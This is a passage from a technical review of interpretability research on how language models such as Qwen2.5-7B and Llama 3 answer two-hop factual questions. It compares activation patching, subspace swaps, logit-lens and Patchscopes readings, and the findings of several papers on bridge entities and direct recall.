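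In the same test on nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families, with 25 directions, removing the country's components destroyed fewer answers in larger models. Larger models may have learned more direct associations between flags and capitals, but they may equally store each country in more places.

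## The country in Qwen2.5-7B: readable at two positions, used at one

The Claude swaps changed the bridge at every token position at once, so they couldn't show which position the model read it from. In the question about Lyon, a model might represent France both at the word "Lyon" and at the end of the question, but use only one of those representations.

### The bridge at the subject and at the end

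Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge at both positions in six open models. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they deleted either the song or its relation to the performer from the prompt, and dropped the question if the model still answered correctly. They then analysed 172 to 656 correctly answered questions per model.

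They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, using a generous criterion. They inserted each state at every layer of a second run, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a success if any continuation named the entity. The table shows the share of correctly answered questions for which this succeeded, with the average layer of the first success in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Bridge at the subject's last token | Bridge at the prompt's last token | Answer at the prompt's last token |
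|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |

In every model, the bridge became readable at the subject several layers before it became readable at the last token. This is consistent with the model identifying John Lennon at the word "Imagine", copying that information to the last token and looking up his wife there. But in three of the models, the answer became readable at the last token earlier, on average, than the bridge did. The averages cover different sets of questions, so this is only a hint that the bridge at the last token may not be a step towards the answer.

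Biran and colleagues tested when information moves by preventing the last token from attending to the subject's last token across seven consecutive layers at a time. If the model then answered incorrectly, those layers had carried information needed for the correct answer. They pooled this test with two ways of reading the bridge at the last token. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, on average at layer 13 in LLaMA 2 7B and layer 29 in LLaMA 3 70B.

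Only the blocking test is causal, and the pooled figures don't show how often it changed the answer. The test also doesn't identify what information passed along the blocked path. A model with a shortcut from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono would still have to pass information from the song's title to the end of the prompt, so blocking that path would harm direct recall too.

### Replacing the whole state at one position

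In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested the two positions separately in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. Each prompt gave three worked examples, followed by "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The test used 25 countries and 1,038 cities for which the model could both name the country and answer the two-hop question. Shalev Merin counted the highest-scoring of the 25 capitals as the model's answer.

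The first experiments replaced the whole hidden state at one position, after one layer, with the state from a prompt about a city in another country. To measure how well the country could be read from the states, Shalev Merin used half of the cities to compute an average state for each country, then assigned each remaining city to the country with the nearest average. Guessing would be right 4% of the time.

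| After layer | Country readable at the city | Answer follows the replacement at the city | Country readable at the last token | Answer follows the replacement at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% | 82–84% | 25% | 0–5% |
| 8 | 94–96% | 82–84% | 81% | 0–5% |
| 12 | 94–96% | 82–84% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 16 | 94–96% | 72% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 20 | 94–96% | 58% | 92–100% | 0–5% |
| 24 | 94–96% | 0% | 92–100% | 100% |

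From layer 12 to layer 20, the country is almost perfectly readable at the last token, but replacing the entire hidden state there hardly ever changes the answer. By layer 24, the replacement always changes the answer because the hidden state now contains the capital. A researcher who probed only the last token would have found the country and could easily have mistakenly concluded that the second hop started from it there.

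When Shalev Merin replaced the state at the city's token after layer 12, the last token kept the original country, because earlier layers had already put it there. The answer still changed in more than four fifths of prompts, so the copy at the last token was usually not enough to preserve the original answer.

These tests record only which capital scores highest, so the last-token copy could still contribute. In the invented Lyon example, a swap could move the logits by 8 units and still leave Paris with the highest score. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a check for contributions that other positions mask. They replace the states at two positions together and subtract the effect of replacing one alone. In Qwen2.5-7B, this would mean replacing the states at the city and the last token together, then subtracting the change in logits from replacing the city state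 alone.

Whole-state replacement is also limited because it replaces the city's identity along with everything else. Swapping Lyon's whole state for Seville's would therefore produce Madrid even in a model that went straight from cities to capitals. In the first row of the table, after layer 4, the replacement already works as well as it does after any later layer, although the country is readable for only about half of the cities. The remaining layers can work out the country from the city's identity.

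Replacing a city's state with that of another city in the same country left the answer unchanged 99% of the time. Inserting the state from a country's name produced that country's capital 96% to 100% of the time. Inserting the state from a person's name changed the answer to the capital of that person's country in 63% to 70% of prompts. The later layers can evidently use the state from anything that identifies a country, not just a city.

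### Swapping only the country

Shalev Merin next tried to replace the country and leave the rest of the city's state alone. The procedure uses a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few chosen directions:

1. Take half of the cities and average the hidden states for each country, at one position and after one layer.
2. Subtract the overall average from each of the 25 country averages. One of the resulting differences follows from the others, so together they span 24 dimensions.
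3. Build a second subspace in the same way from the input embeddings of the cities' names, and remove its directions from the first.
4. Take a city from the other half, and replace only the part of its state that lies in the remaining subspace with the corresponding part from a city in another country.

If the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the new state is:

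h′ = h + PPᵀ(h_partner − h)

Shalev Merin made this replacement after layers 8, 12 and 16 in the same run.

The third step is needed because a city's name carries some information about its country. Many German towns end in "-burg", for example, and the name embeddings alone were enough to identify the country 38% of the time. The country averages could therefore include information about common parts of names, and swapping it might change the answer by making the model treat the city as a different one.

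Shalev Merin found a clear case of this problem in arithmetic, using pairs of equations such as "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2", followed by a question about a. In 30% of pairs, swapping the directions for b at the end of the second equation changed the value of b that the model later wrote. Removing the directions for the digit the model had just read lowered this to 2%, so most of the apparent effect of b had come from a copy of one of its inputs.

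With cities, the safeguard made almost no difference:

| What the experiment replaced | Answer follows, city's token | Answer follows, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Country subspace | 79% | 0% |
| Country subspace, name removed | 79% | 0% |
| Name subspace | 0% | 0% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0% | 0% |

Swapping just 24 dimensions at the city's token changed the answer 93% as often as replacing the whole state.

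The 95% confidence interval for the subspace swap runs from 73% to 84%. An average over many French cities contains little that is specific to Lyon, so the swap leaves most of the city's identity in place. If the model relied on a direct link between Lyon and Paris, the swap should have had little effect. The subspace also worked with states from people's names, though less well. It moved the answer in 52% of these trials, compared with 76% for the whole state.

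As with the Dallas swaps, the inserted states may already contain the new answer, because every prompt was a question about a capital. Taking the states from questions about currencies would avoid this problem.

### Dormant directions

A subspace swap can also change the answer through a part of the state that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units and reproduces its input. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third.

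The first unit is disconnected, because nothing reads it. The second is dormant, meaning that it never varies in normal use but would affect the output if it did. Suppose the experimenter patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
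| Input 1, patched along the diagonal of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch produces the right output without touching the unit that carries the signal. The two inputs differ along the diagonal only because unit 1 differs, but moving the state along the diagonal also changes unit 2, which then drives the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that such a change takes the network outside its natural states by definition, since dormant directions don't vary across inputs.

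Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In one example of their task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name the recipient. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. Patching along the learned direction in one MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching the entire layer strengthened that preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that later components could read, the effect fell to 13.5%.

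Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that good explanations also fail the proposed test. Their example is unit 3 of the toy network, which does carry the signal. Keeping only the readable part of that unit's direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

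That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the direction gives 5, and so does the readable part of the misleading diagonal. The test can't distinguish the two in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' criticism by a different argument.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the learned direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't reverse the choice alone.

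For two-hop questions, the label matters less than whether the model produces the effect in an ordinary run. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore compare every learned direction with whole-state replacement at the same place. They show that, for small changes, the effects of changing perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of changing the whole state, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the toy network, the diagonal raises the output by 4, and the direction perpendicular to it within units 1 and 2 lowers it by 4. Whole-state replacement changes both directions, so their effects cancel.

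Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such excesses were common when they compared the two methods across six small models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 16,489 of these, changing the direction trained with the usual objective had a significantly larger effect than changing the whole state. At 4,300, changing the learned direction affected the output although changing the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

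Intervening on directions computed from differences between averages, without training on the output, had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole state. Shalev Merin also built the country subspace from averages, and the results show no sign of a dormant route. At the city's token, swapping the subspace worked slightly less often than replacing the whole state, and at the last token neither had any effect. Since replacing the whole state had already failed there, the subspace swap's failure shows only that the swap didn't create a false effect.

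### When a failed swap is informative

A failed swap needs a positive control at the same place, because later computation may undo any change made there. Shalev Merin encountered this when testing whether Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times in a loop, used a + b to solve word problems that required a + b − c. After the first loop, even swapping the directions for the final answer changed the output in only 0.9% of pairs, because the later loops restored the original. A failed swap of a + b at that point would not have shown that the model didn't use a + b. After the third loop, swapping the answer's directions changed the output in 90% of pairs, and swapping those for a + b changed it in 1.7%. This failure is more informative, though an answer the model had already formed could have overridden the change.

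The control should also match the strength of the signal. To study this, Shalev Merin trained five small transformers from scratch to combine two numbers, look up the result in a fixed table and add a third number. The intermediate result never appeared in the text. Swapping it at a semicolon eight tokens before the answer worked in all five models, with success rates 60 to 98 percentage points higher than when swapping a random subspace. The same swap failed in all five control models, whose task didn't require the intermediate result. That result was also readable at the meaningless filler tokens after the semicolon, but swapping it there had no effect.

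In the same small models, an overly strict safeguard produced a false negative. Removing the directions for both input numbers left only 26% to 44% of the intermediate result's subspace. The swap then met the criterion for "used" in three of the five models. In one of the other two, it met the criterion for "not used", even though the swap changed the answer in 97% of pairs without this safeguard.

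Removing the name directions in the city experiment left 99% of the country's subspace intact, so the same problem is unlikely there. But this also made the country an easy case, so its successful swap doesn't show that the method would detect a faint bridge in a large model.

The bridge might also pass through untested positions. In further arithmetic experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, Shalev Merin therefore went through every layer and replaced its output at all five tokens between the second equation and the token just before the answer. The two problems in each pair had the same final answer but different intermediate values, as in 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. Carrying the 4 into the first problem should give 5, which is neither problem's answer. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Shalev Merin replaced the original digit's token.

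So the model was not carrying the intermediate value alone through those five tokens, although a probe could read it at one of them with up to 58% accuracy. When the final answers differed, the replacement produced the partner's answer in 8% of pairs, so it may have weakly transferred the answer, or the intermediate value together with the other number. The contrast with the cities suggests that Qwen2.5-7B handles the two tasks differently. It holds the country at the city's token from early on, but in arithmetic it still depends on the original digits until about layer 23.

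Shalev Merin's two-hop result comes from one model, one kind of question and a few positions. The swap would not change a bridge stored outside the subspace of country averages, but replacing the whole hidden state at the same position would.

### The heads that carry information forward

If the model uses the country at the city's token, attention heads must carry either the country or something derived from it to the end of the prompt. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for such heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using two-hop questions in five languages. They estimated how much each head mattered for three kinds of question and combined the results:

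Score = z(first hop) + z(two-hop) − z(second hop)

Here z is a head's importance relative to all the other heads. A high score should indicate a head that matters when the model has to find the bridge, but not when the question names it. In practice, the ranking depended mostly on the two-hop term. Kim and colleagues then removed heads one at a time and kept those whose removal made the correct answer less likely. This left 70 heads shared across languages in Llama and 42 in Qwen, out of 5,120 in each model.

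Replacing the outputs of all the shared heads with their averages reduced the typical probability of the correct answer by a factor of 2.3 to 8, depending on the model and language. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers reduced it by at most about 5%. Kim and colleagues also doubled the shared heads' outputs on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 12% to 52% of the failures, while doubling the outputs of random heads corrected an average of 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

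There is causal evidence that these sets of heads affect two-hop answers, but the comparison with random heads exaggerates how special they are, because Kim and colleagues selected them partly for the harm their removal caused. A stricter control would use heads that matter as much as these do for single-fact questions. Most of the selected heads in Llama lie between layers 14 and 38, a range that includes the average layer at which Biran and colleagues first detected a transfer in LLaMA 3 70B.

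The evidence that the heads carry the bridge is weaker. Kim and colleagues checked this with Patchscopes only for a separate group of heads specific to each language. They read the hidden state of the whole layer instead of the head's own output, and counted a single success across several trials as enough. They never swapped the bridge. The heads could instead carry the subject, the relation or a partly formed answer, and removing them would still harm two-hop recall. Copying the heads' outputs from a question with a different bridge, as in the Gemma experiment, would show whether the answer changes to match that bridge.

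## Correct answers with no readable bridge, or with the answer readable first

In Qwen2.5-7B, the country is readable at the end of the question, but replacing it there doesn't change the answer. A model can also answer correctly when the bridge isn't readable anywhere. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found many such cases, mostly in particular kinds of question.

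They tested 18 tasks that each combine two steps. Some chain two facts, such as film to director to birth year, or landmark to country to capital. Others transform words or numbers, for example by finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, or by adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompt gave ten examples with answers and then a new input, and named neither step. In the film task, one example was "Cape Fear" followed by "1942", the year its director, Martin Scorsese, was born.

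The analysis covers only examples where the model got both single steps and their combination right. Some tasks can also be done in the other order. For example, a model can translate "bogus" into Spanish before finding its opposite. For these tasks, the model also had to get the steps of the other order right. Llama 3 3B, the study's main model, had at least ten usable examples in 12 of the 18 tasks.

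To measure readability, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and at every token from the new input to the end of the prompt:

Score = highest value of 1 ÷ (rank of the bridge's first token), over all these layers and positions

The example scores 1 if "authentic" is the top-ranked word anywhere, 0.5 if its best rank is second, and 0.05 if its best rank is twentieth. When a task's steps can be done in either order, the intermediate value from either order counts.

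### Readable antonyms, unreadable directors

In the antonym task, the bridge was readable in nearly every example. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", "authentic" typically ranked first in the middle layers before the Spanish word replaced it. In the film task, the director was readable in almost no examples. In the arithmetic tasks, the intermediate number's readability depended even on whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling.

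Across all the tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick take this split as a sign of two mechanisms, one that computes the bridge and one that goes directly to the answer, but the scale itself produces much of it. An example scores between those limits only if its best rank is from third to tenth, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. If best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100,000, 86% of examples would fall in the two extreme groups even without two mechanisms. The difference between tasks is better evidence for two mechanisms.

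The bridge's readability was a weak predictor of whether the model would answer correctly. Across tasks, the average readability score explained 22% of the variance in accuracy (r² = 0.22). When Khandelwal and Pavlick pooled all the tasks, the bridge was clearer in examples the model answered correctly than in those it got wrong. This difference was probably due to the mix of tasks, because within individual tasks the bridge was often readable even when the model answered incorrectly.

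### A fixed shift from input to answer

What did predict readability was how the model's vectors for inputs and answers are arranged. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether a task works as a translation, in the geometric sense of moving every point by the same distance in the same direction. For a task with input x and answer y, they looked for a single vector t such that:

e(x) + t ≈ u(y)

Here e(x) is the average input embedding of the tokens in x, and u(y) is the output layer's vector for the first token of y. Suppose, with invented two-dimensional vectors, that e(Lyon) = (1, 2) and u(Paris) = (3, 5), while e(Seville) = (4, 1) and u(Madrid) = (6, 4). Adding (2, 3) to either city's vector gives the vector for the right capital, so a model could get from the city to the capital without representing the country.

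They estimated the shift t from 100 examples of each task, then measured how closely the shifted inputs pointed in the same direction as the answers on the remaining examples. The bridge was less readable when the fit was better (r² = 0.65; average over five models, 0.66).

This relationship is strong, but it is based on only 12 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.65 would run from about 0.19 to 0.89, but they aren't fully independent, since three of them require finding an antonym and differ only in the language of the translation. When Khandelwal and Pavlick measured readability with a version of Patchscopes instead of the logit lens, r² fell to 0.30.

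A good fit may also reflect how similar the answers are to each other. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of "1942" is "194". Most birth years of film directors therefore begin with one of a small set of similar tokens. A shift towards the middle of that set would fit fairly well for any film, even if the model had no specific link between *Cape Fear* and 1942. The results for single steps are consistent with this concern. A translation's fit to the second step alone, such as director to birth year, also predicted readability (r² = 0.51), while its fit to the first step did not (r² = 0.02), and only the second step has the same answers as the full task.

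*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used the same dataset to predict which combinations a model gets wrong. It took one hidden state from each single-step question, such as the author of *1984* and the birth year of George Orwell, and measured the angle between them. Llama 3.2 3B combined the steps more reliably when the two states were closer to perpendicular. When examples were grouped by this measure, the correlation between the measure and accuracy was −0.855, though grouping averages out much of the variation between individual questions. Lu and colleagues attribute the errors to interference, meaning that later layers cannot easily distinguish similar directions. If so, the angle should matter less in tasks like the film one, where the model may not need to hold the two steps separately.

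### Patching between tasks that share a first step

The logit lens can't show that a readable bridge affects the answer, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran an activation patching experiment. It used pairs of tasks with the same first step and different second steps, such as antonym then Spanish and antonym then German:

1. Run the model on a German example, such as "philosophical" → "practical" → "praktisch".
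2. Take the hidden state from the position and layer where the bridge is most readable, using only examples where the bridge ranks first or second there.
3. Run the model on a Spanish example, such as "bogus" → "authentic" → "auténtico", and insert the saved state at layer 18, about 71% of the way through the query's tokens. This is where readable bridges typically peaked.
4. Record how the model's support for four candidate answers changes.

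The table shows the average changes on the antonym tasks for examples with a readable bridge. The words illustrate each candidate.

| Candidate | Bridge | Second step | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| auténtico | Original | Original (Spanish) | −0.95 |
| práctico | From the patch | Original (Spanish) | +0.20 |
| authentisch | Original | From the patch (German) | −0.40 |
| praktisch | From the patch | From the patch (German) | +0.24 |

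The second row matters most because "Práctico" combines the inserted bridge with the step that the receiving prompt required. It is not the right answer to either prompt, so copying a German answer can't explain its increase. The experiment with telephone codes in Gemma used the same principle.

But the effect is small. Support for the original answer fell by almost five times as much as support for "práctico" rose, so the patch mostly disrupted the computation. The German answer gained slightly more than the Spanish one, which suggests that the inserted state carried either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German.

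The antonym tasks are also an unusually favourable case. "Practical", "práctico" and "praktisch" express the same concept, so the second step only changes the language, whereas looking up a director's year of birth requires a second fact. The two closest tasks in the experiment went from a product to its maker, and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters, and their effects were even smaller. Patching from "add 10, then double" into "add 100, then double" mainly made the original answer less likely and the source prompt's answer more likely, which doesn't show that the model used an intermediate number.

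Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the test on examples where the bridge never ranked above fifth. They again inserted states from examples with a readable bridge, but the states had less effect. The effect was also smaller within the product tasks, so differences between tasks can't fully explain the drop. The result is consistent with the model not using a bridge in these examples. But the experimenters chose the insertion point from examples with a readable bridge, and it may be the wrong place for the others.

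The film task has the clearest sign of direct recall, but it was not suitable for this test because no other task in the set starts by going from a film to its director.

### How a bridge could go undetected

A score near zero means the bridge's first token ("Martin" for Scorsese) does not rank near the top of the model's output vocabulary at any position. The model could still represent Scorsese without favouring that token, just as Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented Tchaikovsky along a direction that the single-token lens missed. It could also represent only part of what identifies him, such as his generation, nationality and other films, and derive 1942 from that. The Patchscopes check gave similar results to the logit lens, but it too looked for a single next token.

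Antonyms may be so much easier to find because of what the second step requires. Translating "authentic" requires the word itself, which the logit lens detects, whereas recalling a person's birth year requires knowledge about that person, for which the name may be of little use.

*Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also used prompts that consisted only of examples, but found a readable intermediate answer much more consistently. Most of its 15 tasks ended with an operation on a word, such as writing it in capitals, giving its first letter or translating it. The researchers also blocked attention to the worked examples from a chosen layer onwards. When the block started at an early layer, a model that should turn "fast" into "Slow" tended to answer "slow", but when it started later, the model answered "Slow". So the model picked up the first step from the examples at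 an earlier layer than the second.

Prompts without relations therefore don't prevent composed recall, but they may make direct recall more likely for facts. A prompt such as "The birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*" specifies the intermediate step, but a list that pairs films with years doesn't, so the model may treat it as a single relation. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out the relations to avoid biasing the model towards composed recall. They also measured accuracy with added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", and found that the gap between solving each step separately and combining them closed faster as models grew. Repeating the readability analysis with the word "director" in the prompt would show how far the film result depends on the format.

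A more sensitive test, which doesn't depend on finding the director's name, could average the hidden states for several films by each director, as Shalev Merin did for cities in each country, and replace one director's average with another's. If the model then gave the second director's birth year, it would be using a bridge that can't be read with the logit lens.

### Longer chains, with the answer readable first

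If a model works through a chain one step at a time, each entity should appear at an earlier layer than the next. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. They used GPT-J 6B, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B, and analysed the questions that the model answered correctly both in full and as separate single-fact questions. As Biran and colleagues had done for two-hop questions, they used Patchscopes to read the last tokens of the subject and the question, and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared.

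These are the average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32:

| Hops | First bridge at the subject | First bridge at the last token | Second bridge at the last token | Third bridge at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 11.8 | – | – | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 | – | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

At the last token, the answer became readable first and the first bridge last, the reverse of the order step-by-step recall predicts. In four-hop questions, the answer became readable there even before the first bridge did at the subject, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. Where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

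The evidence is weaker for GPT-J. At the last token, its answers also tended to become readable before the bridges did, but on average the first bridge still appeared at the subject earlier than the answer appeared. In four-hop questions, the first bridge appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

An early reading can also be an accident. Patchscopes produces fairly random text when it reads early layers, and this text often mentions common entities such as countries. If a common answer turned up by chance in 2% of readings, it would appear at least once 86% of the time over 32 layers with three readings each. Recording the earliest appearance favours these accidents. A rare bridge name would seldom appear by chance. If longer chains more often end in a country, a language or a continent, this would make inversion look more common as the number of hops grows.

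To address this problem, Liu and colleagues measured how similar each generated text was to the question and discarded the least similar 90%. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer still appeared before the first bridge, but under one version of the filter the gap shrank to 5.8 for the answer against 5.9 for the bridge. A direct check would count how often Patchscopes produces the same answer when applied to an unrelated question. The filter also can't detect text inversion, the problem that Li and colleagues studied, because text produced this way would resemble the question.

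The questions may favour shortcuts. The counts of correct and incorrect answers give Llama 3 8B a success rate of 59% on two-hop MQuAKE questions for which it knew every fact, and 41% on both three-hop and four-hop questions. Detkov and colleagues measured a far lower rate on four-hop questions in much newer and larger models. The datasets differ in other ways, but an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to be that much better at recalling four facts in sequence. Llama could probably guess or directly recall many of the MQuAKE answers, unlike answers in datasets that filter out shortcuts. If so, the four-hop questions that a model answers correctly would mainly be those where an early answer is least surprising.

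### Recall and extract

Liu and colleagues propose that a model doesn't resolve the hops in a fixed sequence. In their account, MLPs in early layers recall many facts related to the text so far, each with some probability. At the subject, successive layers add knowledge about it. At later tokens, the wording so far can trigger recall of a likely answer directly. Attention heads in later layers then extract whatever is relevant to the question. A clear sequence from bridge to answer is just the most probable pattern in two-hop questions. Errors occur when the early layers recall too little about the later hops or the later layers fail to extract the answer, even though the model has learned each fact separately.

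They express this as a sum over possible paths:

P(answer) ≈ P(step by step) × P(every step succeeds) + P(direct) × P(answer given direct recall) + other paths

This would explain why direct recall matters more in longer chains. Suppose the step-by-step path has a probability of 0.6 and each step succeeds 80% of the time, while direct recall has a probability of 0.3 and succeeds half the time. For two hops, the paths contribute 0.38 and 0.15, so direct recall supplies 28% of the total. For four hops, the step-by-step contribution falls to 0.25, and direct recall's share rises to 38%. A weaker model, with a lower success rate at each step, would show the same shift.

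The formula is best taken as an analogy. A language model computes all the paths at once and adds their effects to the same hidden states, rather than choosing one path at random on each run. Liu and colleagues also did not measure the probabilities of the paths.

They did test where the relevant information sits, by adding noise:

1. Run the model on the question and record the probability of the correct answer.
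2. Add random (Gaussian) noise to the subject's input embeddings, run the model again and save its internal states.
3. Run the original question once more, replacing the state at position i and layer l with the noisy version.
4. Calculate the loss of probability.

IE(i, l) = P_clean(answer) − P_patched(answer)

If the probability falls from 60% to 45%, the effect is 0.15. Earlier work usually restored a clean state in a noisy run. Liu and colleagues did the reverse because noise in the subject disrupts every path from the start, which makes it hard to tell what a later state contributes.

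In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens of the question did more damage than replacing them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing states at the last tokens did much less damage than replacing them at the subject. Noise in the later attention layers at the last token also had a larger effect in longer chains. Liu and colleagues conclude that early recall at the end of the question acts like an intuition about the answer, and that this intuition has more influence in weaker models and on harder questions.

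The results fit that account but don't establish it. The noise is added only to the subject, so the clean and noisy states at the last token differ only in what they have received from the subject. The experiment shows that GPT-J needs information from the subject to reach the end of the question at an early stage. That information could be an early answer, but it could also be the subject's name or a bridge to the next hop. The comparison between a stronger and a weaker model also relies on two models that differ in much more than ability, and GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly. Finally, the method is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that a model can still recover the right completion when the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original version of this technique.

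### What an early answer would rule out

A hidden state depends only on earlier layers, at the same or earlier positions. So if the answer is really present at the last token after layer 4, it can't have come from a bridge entity that doesn't form until layer 5. The model must have produced at least that copy of the answer by a shortcut. This contradicts the idea that the model never represents an entity until it has found the previous one in the chain.

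The model may still use the bridge when the answer is readable first. The early copy of the answer may have no effect on the output, or it may be a weak guess that composed recall later confirms or overrules. At the last token in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, nothing present before the late layers was decisive. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) found a similar delay in single-step tasks, across four model architectures and eight kinds of prompt. At the last token, information about the relation began to control the output in the middle layers, but information about the particular input, such as which country the prompt named, did so only in late layers.

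A weak early guess could still matter when combined with a weak bridge route, since both add to the same logits. Detkov and colleagues found that models did much better on six-hop questions with two weak sources than with either alone. The models correctly answered 2–6% of the questions from memory alone and 4–29% from facts in the prompt about entities with invented names. When the prompt gave the facts with the real names, so that a model could use both sources, they answered 36–71%.

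### Several candidate bridges at once

A model may also hold several possible bridges at once. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of asking for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. The middle layers of Llama 2 13B favoured "yellow" and other colours such as "brown" and "green", and the output favoured the corresponding letters.

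Their main dataset had 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, such as the country's capital, currency or calling code. They used the logit lens to score 117 countries in a middle layer, and then fitted a linear model that predicts the final logits of all the candidate answers from these scores:

Answer logits ≈ Q × country logits

Q is a matrix that depends on the second hop but not on the celebrity. If the model gives France a high score and Belgium a moderate one, Q should predict a high score for Paris and a moderate one for Brussels. From about two thirds of the way through the layers, the country scores explained more than half the variance in the answer scores, averaged over the 14 types of question. In Llama 2 13B, they explained 86% of the variance for calling codes but only 22% for country names in Russian.

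The pattern partly carried over to invented names. Shalev and colleagues fitted the matrix on real celebrities and applied it to 100 made-up names, where it still explained over 30% of the variance on average. A name can suggest several countries even when the model has no information about the person, and the candidate answers then reflect that uncertainty.

They also ranked the candidate countries by strength and checked whether the matching answers came in the same order. For capitals, the rank correlation at two thirds of the depth was at least 0.92 in three of the four models, but −0.10 in Llama 3 8B. For numeric country codes, the correlation ranged from 0.95 in Mistral 7B to −0.96 in Llama 2 7B. Parallel candidates may therefore be common, but they don't determine the order of the answers in every model.

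Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test causation. They argue that the matching order makes it hard to believe the two sets of scores are independent. But a common cause would produce the same match. If a name is strongly associated with Spain and weakly with Portugal, it could raise Madrid above Lisbon by direct recall while also raising Spain above Portugal. Shalev and colleagues also found that country scores in the middle layers predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores in those layers did. That comparison is uneven for some questions, such as those about calling codes, where there are 117 countries but only nine possible first digits.

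Their intervention for tracing the flow of information is more informative. They set the states at every position except the last to zero, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the drop shrank quickly after layer 15 and was minimal from layer 25, so by then the last token held nearly everything the model needed. But countries were still far more readable at the last token than answers, which became more readable than countries only at around layer 30. Either the second hop started from the countries at the last token, unlike in Qwen2.5-7B, or the answer was already present in a form that the logit lens couldn't read.

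If the model uses all the parallel candidates, a removal test that deletes "yellow" from its hidden states on the banana question should change the output to "b" for brown or "g" for green, rather than leave the model without an answer. A model with a direct link from bananas to the letter would still output "y".

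## Small models trained on invented facts

Llama 3 8B may have answered some four-hop questions from memorised associations, but outsiders can't search its training text to check. Training a small model from scratch on invented facts removes this problem. The experimenter writes every fact, chooses which pairs of facts to combine in two-hop training questions, and withholds the other pairs. A model that correctly answers a question about a withheld pair can't be repeating a memorised answer. If the facts are random, it also can't guess the answer from a name, as a model might guess the yen from "Haruto Sakamoto".

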